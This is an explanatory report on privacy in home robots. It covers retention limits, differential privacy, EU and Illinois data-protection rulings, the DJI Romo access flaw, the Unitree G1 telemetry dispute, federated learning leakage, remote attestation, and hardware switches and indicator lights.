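A short retention limit reduces what a thief can find on the day of a break-in. If a maker keeps video for one day instead of 30, the thief gets a thirtieth as much. But an intruder who goes unnoticed for two months can copy each day's video before the system deletes it, and ends up with about 61 days of video under the one-day limit, compared with 90 under the 30-day limit. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that a contractor has already made.

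Legiscope's *GDPR Data Minimisation and Storage Limitation in Practice* explains that a short retention period doesn't legally excuse unnecessary collection. A robot that films a bathroom for no reason breaks the data minimisation rule even if it deletes the video within an hour.

### Adding noise to fleet statistics

Some questions about robots are really about the whole fleet, such as how many vacuums get stuck under sofas. For these, a maker can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that no household has much influence on it. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one household's data, and for any set of results S,

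Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one household's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. Smaller values of ε protect people better.

Suppose a maker wants to publish how many of its 100,000 vacuums run on weekday mornings. A burglar thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the vacuum in a particular house runs then, which would suggest that nobody is home. At ε = 1, the published figure can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, which would raise the burglar's estimate to about 73% (2.72 / 3.72). The figure could also lower the estimate, but to no less than about 27%.

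| Suspicion beforehand | Highest possible at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |

The guarantee holds even if the burglar knows what every other household's vacuum does, and nobody can undo it later with better software. The disguised maps had no such protection. The count also loses very little accuracy. One household can change it by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the maker can use noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is negligible in a count of 38,000.

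However, privacy losses add up. A maker that publishes a fresh count at ε = 1 on each of five days may have reached ε = 5 for every household, which can turn a 50% suspicion into near certainty. So a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its total ε tells customers very little about how well they are protected. The method also doesn't stop people from learning general patterns. If the statistics show that vacuums mostly run in empty homes, the burglar can infer that any house where they hear one is probably empty.

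The same arithmetic makes the method useless for a video of one kitchen. The dataset contains a single household, so the result would have to be almost as likely if the robot had filmed somebody else's kitchen. If a worktop were divided into 100 squares and a cup placed on one of them at random, a robot that had to report the cup's position at ε = 1 could name the right square at most 2.7% of the time. That is too inaccurate for a robot to work safely near fragile objects.

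Developers can use differential privacy when they train a model on video from many homes, by limiting how much each home can change the model and adding noise. This limits what people can learn about any one household by studying the finished model, but usually makes the model less accurate. It does not protect the videos themselves or stop labellers from watching them.

### When "anonymised" data are still personal

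Under the GDPR, information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information. Companies often call data anonymised after removing the names, which may not meet this standard. If a company replaces names with codes but can still link the codes to people, the data are pseudonymised and remain personal data for that company.

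The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 on pseudonymised data that are passed to somebody else. After the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

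According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, a law firm's article, describes the question as whether the recipient can reasonably identify them. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the SRB's duty to inform them arose when it collected the comments and could itself identify them.

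The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, an article by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the ruling also matters for private companies because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words.

If a robot maker replaces its customers' names with codes and sends their recordings to a labelling contractor, it still has to tell customers about the contractor, whether or not the contractor can identify them. Whether a recording is personal data for the contractor depends on the recording. A video that shows a face and a pharmacy bag with a name on it is personal data for anyone who has it. A floor plan without an address may not be, if the contractor has no reasonable way to find out whose home it is.

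Whether data counts as personal can change over time, because the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone depend on cost and available technology. A contractor might hold a point cloud of a stranger's head that it can't link to anyone today. If cheap software could later match the cloud to photographs online, the contractor would be holding personal data and would have all the duties that come with it, even if it had forgotten about the file years before.

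## What can processing on the robot itself guarantee?

On-device processing means the robot analyses its own data. Makers offer this largely because a contractor can't match a stranger's point cloud to a name if the point cloud never leaves the robot. On-device processing limits where the data goes but, unlike data minimisation, not what the robot records.

### The strict promise and the weaker ones

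The strict version of the promise is that no personal data, raw or derived, leaves the robot. That rules out sending video, maps, transcripts, biometric templates and logs of cleaning times. Even a request for a software update reveals to the maker's server that the robot at a certain internet address is switched on. A robot that meets this standard therefore has to work offline, or connect rarely and send almost nothing.

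Most promises about processing on the robot are weaker. For example, a robot may send only text summaries, such as "person on bathroom floor, 02:14". That summary is a few dozen bytes and contains no picture, but an insurer would want it more than the video.

A robot may also send video only when it needs help. If it attempts 40 tasks a day and gets stuck on one in 50, it will ask for help five or six times a week. Software tends to get stuck on things that were rare in its training data, and someone lying on the floor or a medical device on the bed is rarer than a made bed. The video that leaves the home is therefore probably more private than the average minute of recording.

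A software update can also end a promise of on-device processing. Owners of a few Amazon Echo models in the United States could once have the speaker turn their speech into text and send Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew this option in March 2025 without changing the speakers' hardware, explaining that its new generative AI features relied on its servers.

### Who can still get the data?

Of two robots of the same model, one might keep the strict promise while the other sends video to the maker when the robot needs help.

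| Who wants the data | Strict on-device processing | Video sent when the robot needs help |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's staff | Kept out, except perhaps during repairs | See what the robot sends |
| A thief who copies the maker's server data | Kept out | Gets whatever the maker has stored |
| Police with a demand to the company | Get no recordings | Get whatever the maker has stored |
| A hacker who controls the robot | Not kept out | Not kept out |
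| Another member of the household | Not kept out | Not kept out |
| A future software version | Not kept out | Not kept out |

Labellers and operators can't look at a recording that the maker never receives. However, the maker can get recordings stored on a robot when it is sent in for repair. The owner can prevent this by wiping the robot first, or the maker can encrypt the storage with a key that only the owner has.

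The most valuable protection that processing on the robot offers is probably against people who break into the maker's servers. One break-in there can expose every customer at once, whereas recordings that stay on 100,000 robots are not all stored together.

Police can't get recordings from a company that has none, though with a warrant they can usually take the robot itself. A company that stores nothing may still be able to switch on a microphone remotely. In 2003 a federal appeals court in California ruled against an order that had made a car-assistance company let the FBI listen to conversations in a customer's car. It did so only because the eavesdropping had disabled the emergency service the customer was paying for. A robot maker might not win on that ground if its robots could keep providing their normal service while police listened.

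A hacker who controls the robot gets the sensor data before any software has blurred or deleted it, along with any recordings stored on the robot, such as a month of video. Encrypting the stored data helps if somebody steals the robot and takes it apart, but it helps much less against a hacker in the running software, because the robot has to decrypt its own data to use it.

On-device processing does not protect people from whoever holds the robot's password. A partner who bought the robot to monitor the household can watch its recordings just as easily if the data never leaves the home. Keeping all data at home may even be worse in one respect, because a maker's server can keep a record of who watched what that a court could later request. If the only such record is on the robot, the buyer may be able to delete it.

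A new software version can send whatever the old one kept. Owners could refuse updates, but they would then also miss security fixes.

### The DJI Romo, February 2026

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and built his own app. His credentials should have given him access only to his own vacuum, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could watch their live video, listen through their microphones and put together floor plans of strangers' homes.

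DJI's servers checked that he was a genuine customer but not which vacuums belonged to him, so he could reach other people's vacuums without breaking any encryption or guessing a password. DroneXL (2026), a trade site that covers DJI, reported that his program collected more than 100,000 messages from the devices in nine minutes. He could pick out one vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with its battery at 80%, and draw an accurate plan of the home it was in.

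TweakTown's *Thousands of DJI vacuums hacked across 24 countries, remote access* gives a count of 6,700 vacuums, while TechSpot reports more than 10,000 DJI devices. The larger figure probably includes DJI's portable batteries, which used the same servers and also showed up.

Azdoufal took his findings to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting them. DJI said it had already found the problem itself in late January and had released two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February. It also said the connections had been encrypted throughout.

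The timing is disputed. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still sending him live data, including the one The Verge's journalist was reviewing. DroneXL explains that DJI hadn't yet applied the first patch to all of its servers, so both sides may have been describing the same fix at different stages. But if DJI found the flaw in late January, the cameras stayed reachable for at least ten days afterwards.

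The patches also didn't fix everything Azdoufal had found. One remaining flaw let him view his own Romo's video without entering its security PIN. He reported another that The Verge agreed not to describe until DJI had dealt with it, and on 17 February DJI was promising a fix within weeks. It is unclear whether DJI met that deadline, or whether anyone less scrupulous had found the main flaw before Azdoufal.

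### Why local storage didn't help

When DJI's Romo vacuum went on sale in Europe in October 2025, DroneXL praised it for storing room maps on the device rather than on DJI's servers, and called this "privacy by design". After the incident, the site still considered local storage a real protection, but one that did not cover the live camera feed.

A robot's live video can leave the home without being stored anywhere. When a Romo's owner checks on the cat from work, the video usually travels from the vacuum to a server and then to the owner's phone. The server controls who receives the video, so if it gives access to the wrong person, a stranger can watch even if no one saves it.

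The same seems to apply to the maps. Azdoufal could draw floor plans of homes even though the maps were reportedly stored on the vacuum, presumably because the robots sent map data through the servers to display it in the owners' app. A maker could truthfully say that it stores maps locally even if every map regularly passes through its servers.

DJI's statement about encryption was also true but irrelevant. The encryption ran between each device and the server, so it stopped eavesdroppers but not someone who had access through the server. With end-to-end encryption, only the robot and the owner's phone hold the key, and the server passes on data that it can't read. The same server flaw would then have given Azdoufal thousands of unreadable videos. He might still have been able to steer the vacuums, unless they also checked that each command came from their owner.

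DJI's local data mode on the Romo 2 turns off the connection, which should prevent an error of this kind from exposing a home as long as the owner leaves the mode on. However, the owner then can't use the robot to check on a cat from work.

### What a robot can do without a server

Balance, collision avoidance and emergency stops practically have to run on the robot. A humanoid that starts to fall can't wait for a distant computer to respond, and one walking at a metre a second covers 10 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Robot vacuums also generally build maps and plan routes on board, and many recognise common obstacles there too.

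Software that turns pictures and instructions into arm movements used to be harder to run on the robot, because the models were large. In February 2025 the American company Figure introduced Helix, a model that controls a humanoid's upper body and runs entirely on processors inside the robot. Google DeepMind followed in June 2025 with Gemini Robotics On-Device, which works without a network connection. But Google still recommended its larger model to developers who wanted the best results and didn't need to run the model locally. Robots' computers have improved since, so robots can probably do more chores without a server now.

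Open-ended conversation and planning more often run on a server, since the most capable language models need more memory and power than a robot carries. A robot's computer shares a battery with its motors, and an extra 100 watts of computing uses 400 watt-hours over four hours, a large part of what a battery light enough for a home humanoid can hold. A smaller model can run on the robot and will understand "put the cups away", but it may fail at a long or unusual request.

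Processing on the robot can't keep video in the home when a remote person, such as one of NEO's operators, needs to see the room to help, or when an owner wants to view the home from somewhere else. So a maker that advertises on-device AI may be telling the truth about the AI even if its robot sends live video out of the house every day.

### Learning from robots without collecting recordings

Makers also want recordings for training, and federated learning is the usual proposal for doing without them. McMahan and colleagues at Google described the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). The server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it for a while on its own data and returns only the changed model. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data, and starts again. For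 two robots with n₁ and n₂ examples, whose training produces the model weights w₁ and w₂, the new model is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

When the robot processes its kitchen videos itself, they stay in the home, so labellers can't post them online. But nobody can label them by hand either, so the robot has to learn from something it can observe itself, such as whether a glass slipped.

The updates can reveal the recordings they came from. Take the simplest case, in which a model's first layer multiplies each pixel xⱼ by a weight Wᵢⱼ, adds the products up and adds a constant bᵢ to get an output yᵢ. Training calculates how the error L would change with each weight and each constant:

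∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

Dividing the first number by the second gives xⱼ, the pixel's brightness. If a robot trained on one picture and sent 0.012 and 0.02, the server could calculate that the pixel's brightness was 0.6, and do the same for every other pixel.

Real robots use more complicated models and train on many pictures at a time, so plain division usually isn't enough. The attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) starts with a picture of random noise, works out what update it would have produced, and adjusts the picture until its update matches the real one. Geiping and colleagues extended this to deeper networks in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) and recovered a few recognisable small pictures from an update averaged over 100 pictures. These attacks work best when the device has trained briefly on little data, so a robot that trains overnight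 on thousands of images is a harder target.

An update to a model with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, as much as a hundred ordinary photographs. A maker therefore can't argue that the update is too small to reveal a photograph, although its size doesn't mean that it contains a hundred of them.

Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, hides the individual updates. In outline, each pair of robots agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the total. This works only if the server is honest. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022) that a dishonest server could send every device but one a model rigged to produce an update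 of zeros, so that the total is the remaining household's update.

A maker can also protect the updates with differential privacy, which adds random noise. If each robot adds the noise itself, the household doesn't need to trust the server, but this takes much more noise than adding it once to the total.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the content of what a robot sends, but not when it sends data or how much. The internet provider and whoever manages the router can see both. Someone parked outside can see roughly the same by picking up the Wi-Fi signal, even without the password.

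Video reveals more than most data because of how software compresses it. The software mostly sends what has changed since the last picture, rather than every picture in full. An empty room produces little data until someone walks through it, so the size of the encrypted stream rises and falls with movement in the room.

In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster tested a sleep monitor, an indoor camera, a smart switch and an Amazon Echo. The rate at which the devices sent encrypted data revealed activity such as when somebody went to bed or when the camera detected movement. In *Can You Still See Me?* (2022), Shah and colleagues used software to identify a remotely controlled robot's movements from its encrypted traffic. The software was about 60% accurate, and nearly perfect under some network conditions.

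A robot that processes all its data on board sends very little network traffic for an eavesdropper to measure. If a robot sends video only when it needs help, an eavesdropper can tell from the sudden burst of traffic that something unusual has happened and that a stranger may be looking at it.

Makers can hide the pattern in a robot's traffic by sending data at a constant rate, with filler when there is nothing to report. At 2 megabits a second, that comes to 21.6 gigabytes a day, a lot of data for an idle robot vacuum. Status reports are easier to disguise, because the robot can save them and send one message of a fixed size each night.

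### When does a company control data on someone else's device?

Whether data stays on a device also affects who is legally responsible for it. Most of the relevant American rulings concern BIPA, the Illinois law on face scans and other biometrics. The law applies to companies that possess, collect, capture or otherwise obtain such data.

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, a case about the photo gallery app on Samsung's phones and tablets. Judge Lee's opinion is on FindLaw. The app scans each new picture for faces, makes a template of each face, and groups pictures of the same person. The plaintiffs alleged that users couldn't turn this off and that Samsung alone decided what the app collected and how the phone stored it.

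An earlier district court ruling had rejected the claim partly because the app only grouped nameless faces, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants*. The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric data. It ruled for Samsung, holding that all the verbs in the law require some control over the data and that the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the templates on their phones.

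Courts have disagreed about whether a company controls the biometric data that people's devices collect using its software. In Hazlitt v. Apple (2021), about Apple's Photos app, users alleged that they couldn't delete their face data or disable the feature, and that only Apple could access the data. A federal judge held that this was enough to allege "complete and exclusive control". In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim about the fingerprint and face recognition that unlock Apple's devices, because users captured their own data with a tool Apple had sold them and could turn the features off and delete the data. In Bhavilai v. Microsoft (2024), about face-scanning software in Windows, a federal judge held that controlling the software isn't the same as controlling the scans people make with it.

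The Seventh Circuit sided with Barnett and Bhavilai. Lee compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps people draw by projecting the subject onto paper. The company doesn't control the portraits its customers make.

Lee acknowledged that phones are more advanced than prisms, but a bigger weakness in the comparison is that someone with a camera lucida decides whose face to draw, whereas Samsung's app allegedly measured every face in every picture and gave users no choice. The ruling also goes further than Barnett, where users could turn the features off. Lee responded that Samsung hadn't forced anybody to photograph faces. This is true of a phone, but a home robot photographs people without anyone pressing a button, so a court might decide that its owner isn't "using a tool" in the same sense.

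A car is closer to a robot in this respect. Kathleen deGrasse's arm blocked a camera in her new Hyundai and a warning appeared, which is how she learned that the camera monitored her eyes. When she tried to turn the system off, the cruise control went off too. The salesperson said he hadn't known about the camera. She sued under BIPA, alleging that dealers, repairers and probably the police could retrieve the data by plugging into the car.

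In May 2025 Judge Kennelly dismissed *DeGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America*. The plaintiff had alleged that Hyundai could obtain the data if it chose, but not that it had ever done so. Kennelly contrasted this with a case in which hospital workers' fingerprint scans were stored on the manufacturer's servers as well as on its device.

DeGrasse appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which heard the case in February 2026. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges seemed doubtful that Hyundai had any control over the data, though one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might need to settle the question. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled. The same court issued the Samsung ruling six months after the hearing, so her chances now look poor unless the Illinois Supreme Court takes a different view.

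### Three robots under the control test

Suppose three home robots each make a template of a guest's face so that they can greet the guest next time.

| Robot | Where the guest's template is | Does BIPA apply to the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully local | On the robot, out of the maker's reach | Probably not |
| Local with remote operation | On the robot, which the maker's staff can enter | Depends on what they can reach |
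| Server-based | On the maker's servers | Probably, if the template can identify the guest |

The fully local robot closely matches the Samsung case. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to create and store biometric data only on the user's device, send none of it to anyone's servers, and keep no ability to access, change or use it. It adds that letting users disable the feature and delete the data lowers the risk further.

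Remote operation makes the answer much less certain. Showing an operator the guest's face on a screen probably doesn't bring the maker under BIPA, because the law excludes photographs. But if the operator's software shows the guest's name above their head, or an engineer can download the templates to find out why the robot greeted the wrong person, the maker can use or access the data. The plaintiffs failed to allege that Samsung could do either. A maker that wanted both remote operation and the protection of this ruling would have to separate the templates from the video, so that its staff could access only the video.

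The ruling doesn't help the maker of the server-based robot, though the maker could still argue, as Facebook did in Zellmer's case, that the template doesn't identify anyone. Tyler Zmick, a defence lawyer at Duane Morris, predicted in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) that future cases would depend less on whether a product uses biometrics and more on where the data goes.

Guests who suspect that their template has reached a server will find it hard to prove. The Samsung plaintiffs argued that since users could back up their photographs to Samsung's servers, the face templates probably went there too. They also cited Samsung's privacy policy, in which the company said it "may collect" biometrics. The court thought both arguments too speculative. It accepted that companies know far more about their systems than customers do, but expected plaintiffs to find what they needed in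 patents and other public documents.

In the Samsung case, the templates were on the user's own phone. Serve and Coco run their own delivery robots, so Serve still holds a face scan that never leaves one of its robots. The two companies may have other defences in Chicago, but the defence that the data stayed on the user's own device doesn't apply to them.

### When only the owner is responsible

The Samsung plaintiffs wanted to represent everyone in Illinois whose biometrics Samsung had obtained, including people without Samsung devices. The court expressly included pictures of "friends, family, and other passersby" in its reasoning. So the ruling affects bystanders, who never chose the device, as much as owners.

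A fully local robot protects bystanders by keeping recordings of them off the maker's servers. The maker's staff can't look at the recordings, and a thief who copies the server data won't get them. The maker also can't train a model on bystanders' faces unless it uses a system such as federated learning. For most guests, these protections are worth more than the right to sue a company afterwards.

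But if the law doesn't cover the maker, only the owner can be held responsible. BIPA also binds individuals, so a guest could in theory demand $1,000 from a friend whose robot scanned them at dinner. Few people would, and the friend may not know that the robot makes templates. Asking the maker to delete the template wouldn't help either, because the maker can't access it. A cleaner would have to ask their employer, who may have bought the robot to watch them work.

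European law instead defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to process the data, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to it. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, the court found the community jointly responsible for notes that its members took while preaching door to door, because it had organised and encouraged the preaching. A guest might argue that a maker whose software measures every visitor has likewise decided why and how the robot does so. The maker would reply that it only sold a product, and that the owner chose to use it. The GDPR encourages makers to design products with data protection in mind, but it places the legal duty on controllers.

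If the maker is right, the household exemption may again leave the guest with no claim against anyone. Even without access to the data, the maker could protect the guest by writing software that deletes visitors' templates when they leave, or that never creates them.

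## How can anyone check what a robot does with its data?

A guest can't tell whether a robot's software deletes their face template when they leave, and the robot's owner can hardly tell either. The owner can read the privacy policy, but it only describes what the company intends to do. The owner can also see data passing through the router, but it is encrypted, so they can't see what the robot sent. Security researchers learned more about a humanoid called the G1, but only by taking it apart and running their own software on it, and people still disagree about what they found.

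### Ten minutes of a Unitree G1

The G1 comes from the Chinese company Unitree and costs about $13,500. Most of Unitree's humanoids go to universities, research institutes and individual developers, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026). Few homes have a G1, but outsiders have examined its data traffic more closely than that of any home humanoid.

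In September 2025 the Spanish company Alias Robotics released two papers on the G1, the short *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) and the much longer *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). For ten minutes, the researchers copied the robot's messages just before it encrypted them. The robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting up and sent a status report every 300 seconds. The researchers found no notice telling the user about this and no way to opt out.

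Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and contained the battery's voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the load on every joint, the services that were running, and how busy the computer was. This telemetry included no pictures or sound.

The researchers also found that the microphones fed sound continuously to other software on the robot, and that the robot carried software for streaming video to the cloud. The robot could therefore send sound and video, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote that their "limited telemetry inspection" didn't allow them to confirm that it had done so. The abstract of the longer paper nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmits.

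Mayoral-Vilches reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another in the ten minutes. Heavily compressed speech typically takes about 6 kilobits a second, or 450,000 bytes in ten minutes, which is about twice what the robot sent to both servers combined. Video at a modest 1 megabit a second would take 75 million bytes. So the robot can't have been streaming video, or continuous speech of ordinary quality, to those two servers during that time.

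The same paper gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second. At 1.03 megabits a second, the robot would have sent the first server about 77 million bytes in ten minutes, over 400 times the reported amount. These rates may describe short bursts, but they can't be averages for the same ten minutes.

The byte counts don't rule out that the robot sent private data either. A transcript of ten minutes' talk takes only about 9,000 bytes, so it would have fitted within the totals, as would a few small photographs. Three status reports come to about 14,000 bytes, and it is unclear what made up the rest. The totals also leave out the chat software's separate connection to a third server. A ten-minute laboratory test can't show what a robot sends when somebody is talking to it at home.

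### From "could" to "did"

Some later accounts dropped the researchers' caveat. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reported that captured samples showed the robot sending audio and video. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, a security company's report, makes the same claim in a caption, although its main text includes the word "potentially". An academic survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), describes "recurrent audio capture" being sent to remote servers. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) kept the caveat, reporting that the data "could potentially include" audio and video. All four rely on Alias's research, so they add no evidence of their own.

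In its response on 29 September 2025, Unitree said that its robots work offline by default and go online only if the customer sets this up, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Once online, a robot may send basic information such as its serial number and "health status" to servers in Singapore or the customer's country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation.

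Battery voltages and joint temperatures could reasonably count as health status, so Alias and Unitree agree more than the headlines suggest about what the robot sent. They disagree about where the servers are, which Alias says is China, and about what counts as permission. Unitree seems to treat connecting the robot to Wi-Fi as permission to send the reports. That wouldn't be enough under the European rules on consent, because the customer hasn't been told what the robot will send.

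CIIRC, a Czech robotics and informatics institute, reviewed the evidence in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*. It took the risk seriously and noted that even joint and movement data, collected for long enough, can reveal people's routines and a building's layout. But it called the direct evidence limited, because most of it came from these two papers and nobody had repeated the work widely on other software versions.

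Alias Robotics also sells security for robots, and the longer paper concludes that organisations need AI security tools of the kind Alias develops. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the test, though it doesn't justify dismissing the messages Alias captured, one of which it printed.

Nobody outside Alias Robotics seems to have confirmed its finding about the G1's telemetry. The company's own *Insecure Humanoids* reports that the telemetry continued after Unitree's updates. In May 2026, Posch's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* described an investigation by the video maker Benn Jordan, who found suspicious traffic from a Unitree robot dog to Chinese servers. That was a different model, and Posch doesn't say what the traffic contained. When Unitree exhibited the G1 in Berlin later in 2026, Humanoid Guide knew of no independent audit that had resolved the dispute.

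Researchers have found several ways for outsiders to take over a Unitree G1. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree had largely fixed the latest one by September 2026. Such a fix blocks outsiders but doesn't change what data the robot sends to Unitree.

### Watching the network

The timing and volume of a robot's encrypted traffic can reveal a household's routines to an eavesdropper, but they can also help the owner check on the robot. A record of the traffic at the router also shows which servers the robot contacts, and this is often enough to test a specific claim.

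An owner can test whether a robot's data traffic responds to speech by tossing a coin every five minutes to decide whether to play recorded speech near the robot or keep the room silent. A friend who sees only how much data the robot sent in each period then guesses which periods had speech. The chance of getting ten out of ten right by luck is 1 in 1,024, so if the friend does, the sound is almost certainly affecting what the robot sends out of the house. The robot might be sending a recording, a transcript or just a note that the microphone detected speech.

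A failed guess proves much less, because the robot could store the sound and send it at night, or hide it among other data. It may also send data by another route. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a robot lawnmower, the Hookii Neomow, which had its own mobile data connection. The owner couldn't turn this connection off by any documented means, and none of its traffic passed through the home router.

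The same mower sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption, so the researchers could read it. The G1 was much harder to inspect because it was more secure. Encryption is still the right choice, but a maker could also give owners a readable log of everything the robot sends.

### Opening it up and reading the code

Taking a robot apart shows which sensors and radios it has, even hidden ones, so it is the best way to check a claim such as "no microphone" or "no mobile connection". CIIRC reports that Unitree's published description lists four microphones on the G1. The papers from Alias mention two. The difference may come from different versions of the robot or different ways of counting, and an independent teardown could show which.

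Finding out what the software does is harder. Mayoral-Vilches copied the G1's files and found that a supervising program restarted the telemetry whenever somebody stopped it. Unitree had encrypted the settings in two layers, and he broke only one. He rated the G1's security above that of other commercial robots, but some of the features that earned it that rating also stop an owner from inspecting the software. A teardown's findings apply only to one robot with one version of its software, and CIIRC notes that opening a G1 voids the warranty.

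A maker could publish the robot's source code, the form of a program that engineers write and can read. Anyone could then search it for code that uploads video. But the robot runs a compiled version, and the owner needs to know that it came from the published code. If the maker uses reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source gets a file that is identical bit for bit, and can compare it with the one on the robot. Few people will do this, but anyone who finds a difference can warn everyone else.

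### Remote attestation

Someone who can't open the robot needs another way to find out which software it is running. In remote attestation, a security chip provides signed evidence of this. The chip holds a number h, which it resets when the robot starts. Before each program runs, the robot updates h:

h_new = H(h_old ‖ H(program))

Here ‖ means joining two values end to end, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Because each value depends on the one before, software that loads later can't erase a program from the record. To check the robot, someone sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with h, using a key that never leaves the chip, and that person compares h with the value for the approved software. The random number stops a tampered robot from reusing an answer that the chip signed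 before the tampering.

Attestation at startup proves that the robot started with a particular set of programs, but not that those programs protect anyone's privacy. A robot whose approved software uploads video every night would pass. The check can also miss an attacker who takes control after the programs have loaded. Attestation helps privacy only when outsiders can read the approved software, so it works best with published code and reproducible builds. Mayoral-Vilches lists the lack of attestation while the robot is running among the G1's weaknesses, but adding it would help owners only if Unitree let them run the checks themselves.

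The check also depends on the security chip. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's researchers described a flaw in December 2026 that their AI models had found in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips. Caliptra's developers have since patched the flaw. Outsiders could look for such flaws because the design is open.

Attestation can cover servers as well as robots. Apple publishes the software for some of its AI servers, and its phones send requests only to servers that prove they are running a published version. A robot maker that processes video on its servers could do the same, though it would still have to show what happens to any data it stores.

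### Switches, covers and lights

A switch that cuts the power to a microphone protects people better than any software setting, because a microphone without power produces no signal. The owner needs to know that the switch breaks the circuit, since some mute buttons only send a request to the software. A technician can check this with a meter, and one check is enough because software updates can't change the wiring. Other sensors may still pick up some sound, as the vacuum's LiDAR did in the experiment described earlier.

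Guests can check a lens cover by looking at it, but it has to cover every lens. The G1's depth camera has two infrared cameras beside the colour one, so covering only the colour lens would leave the other two able to film. Some plastics that look black also let infrared light through, and a lens cover doesn't block a LiDAR unit elsewhere on the body.

How reliable a camera's indicator light is depends on how it is wired. If software controls the light, an intruder or a careless update can turn it off while the camera films. Even a wired light can fail, as Brocker and Checkoway showed with some older Apple laptops in *iSeeYou* (2014). Apple had connected the light to a signal that put the camera on standby, but the researchers reprogrammed the camera to ignore that signal and filmed with the light off. Wiring the light into the camera's power supply is safer, because the camera then can't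 get power without lighting it.

Even a light that always comes on with the camera can't show whether the robot is using the picture to avoid a chair or sending it to a stranger. On a humanoid, the light would be on during every chore, much like a recording light on a delivery robot. Owners can switch off a microphone much more often than they can switch off or cover a camera, because a robot needs to see to load a dishwasher but doesn't need to hear.

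### Running without a network

Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only complete isolation can guarantee that a G1 sends nothing out. An isolated G1 would lose software updates, including security fixes, as well as remote control and some AI features. Other robots would lose more or less, depending on how much they rely on a server or, like NEO, on a remote operator.

For most organisations, CIIRC recommends a compromise in which they put the robot on a separate network, block every outside connection they haven't approved, and run its speech and vision models on a nearby computer. The robot can still communicate with its operator in the same building. A guest Wi-Fi network at home usually only keeps the robot away from the household's other devices and still lets it connect to the maker's server. Owners of some robot vacuums can install Valetudo, a free program that replaces that server and keeps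 commands and maps in the home. Installing it takes some technical skill, and it doesn't replace all of the maker's software.

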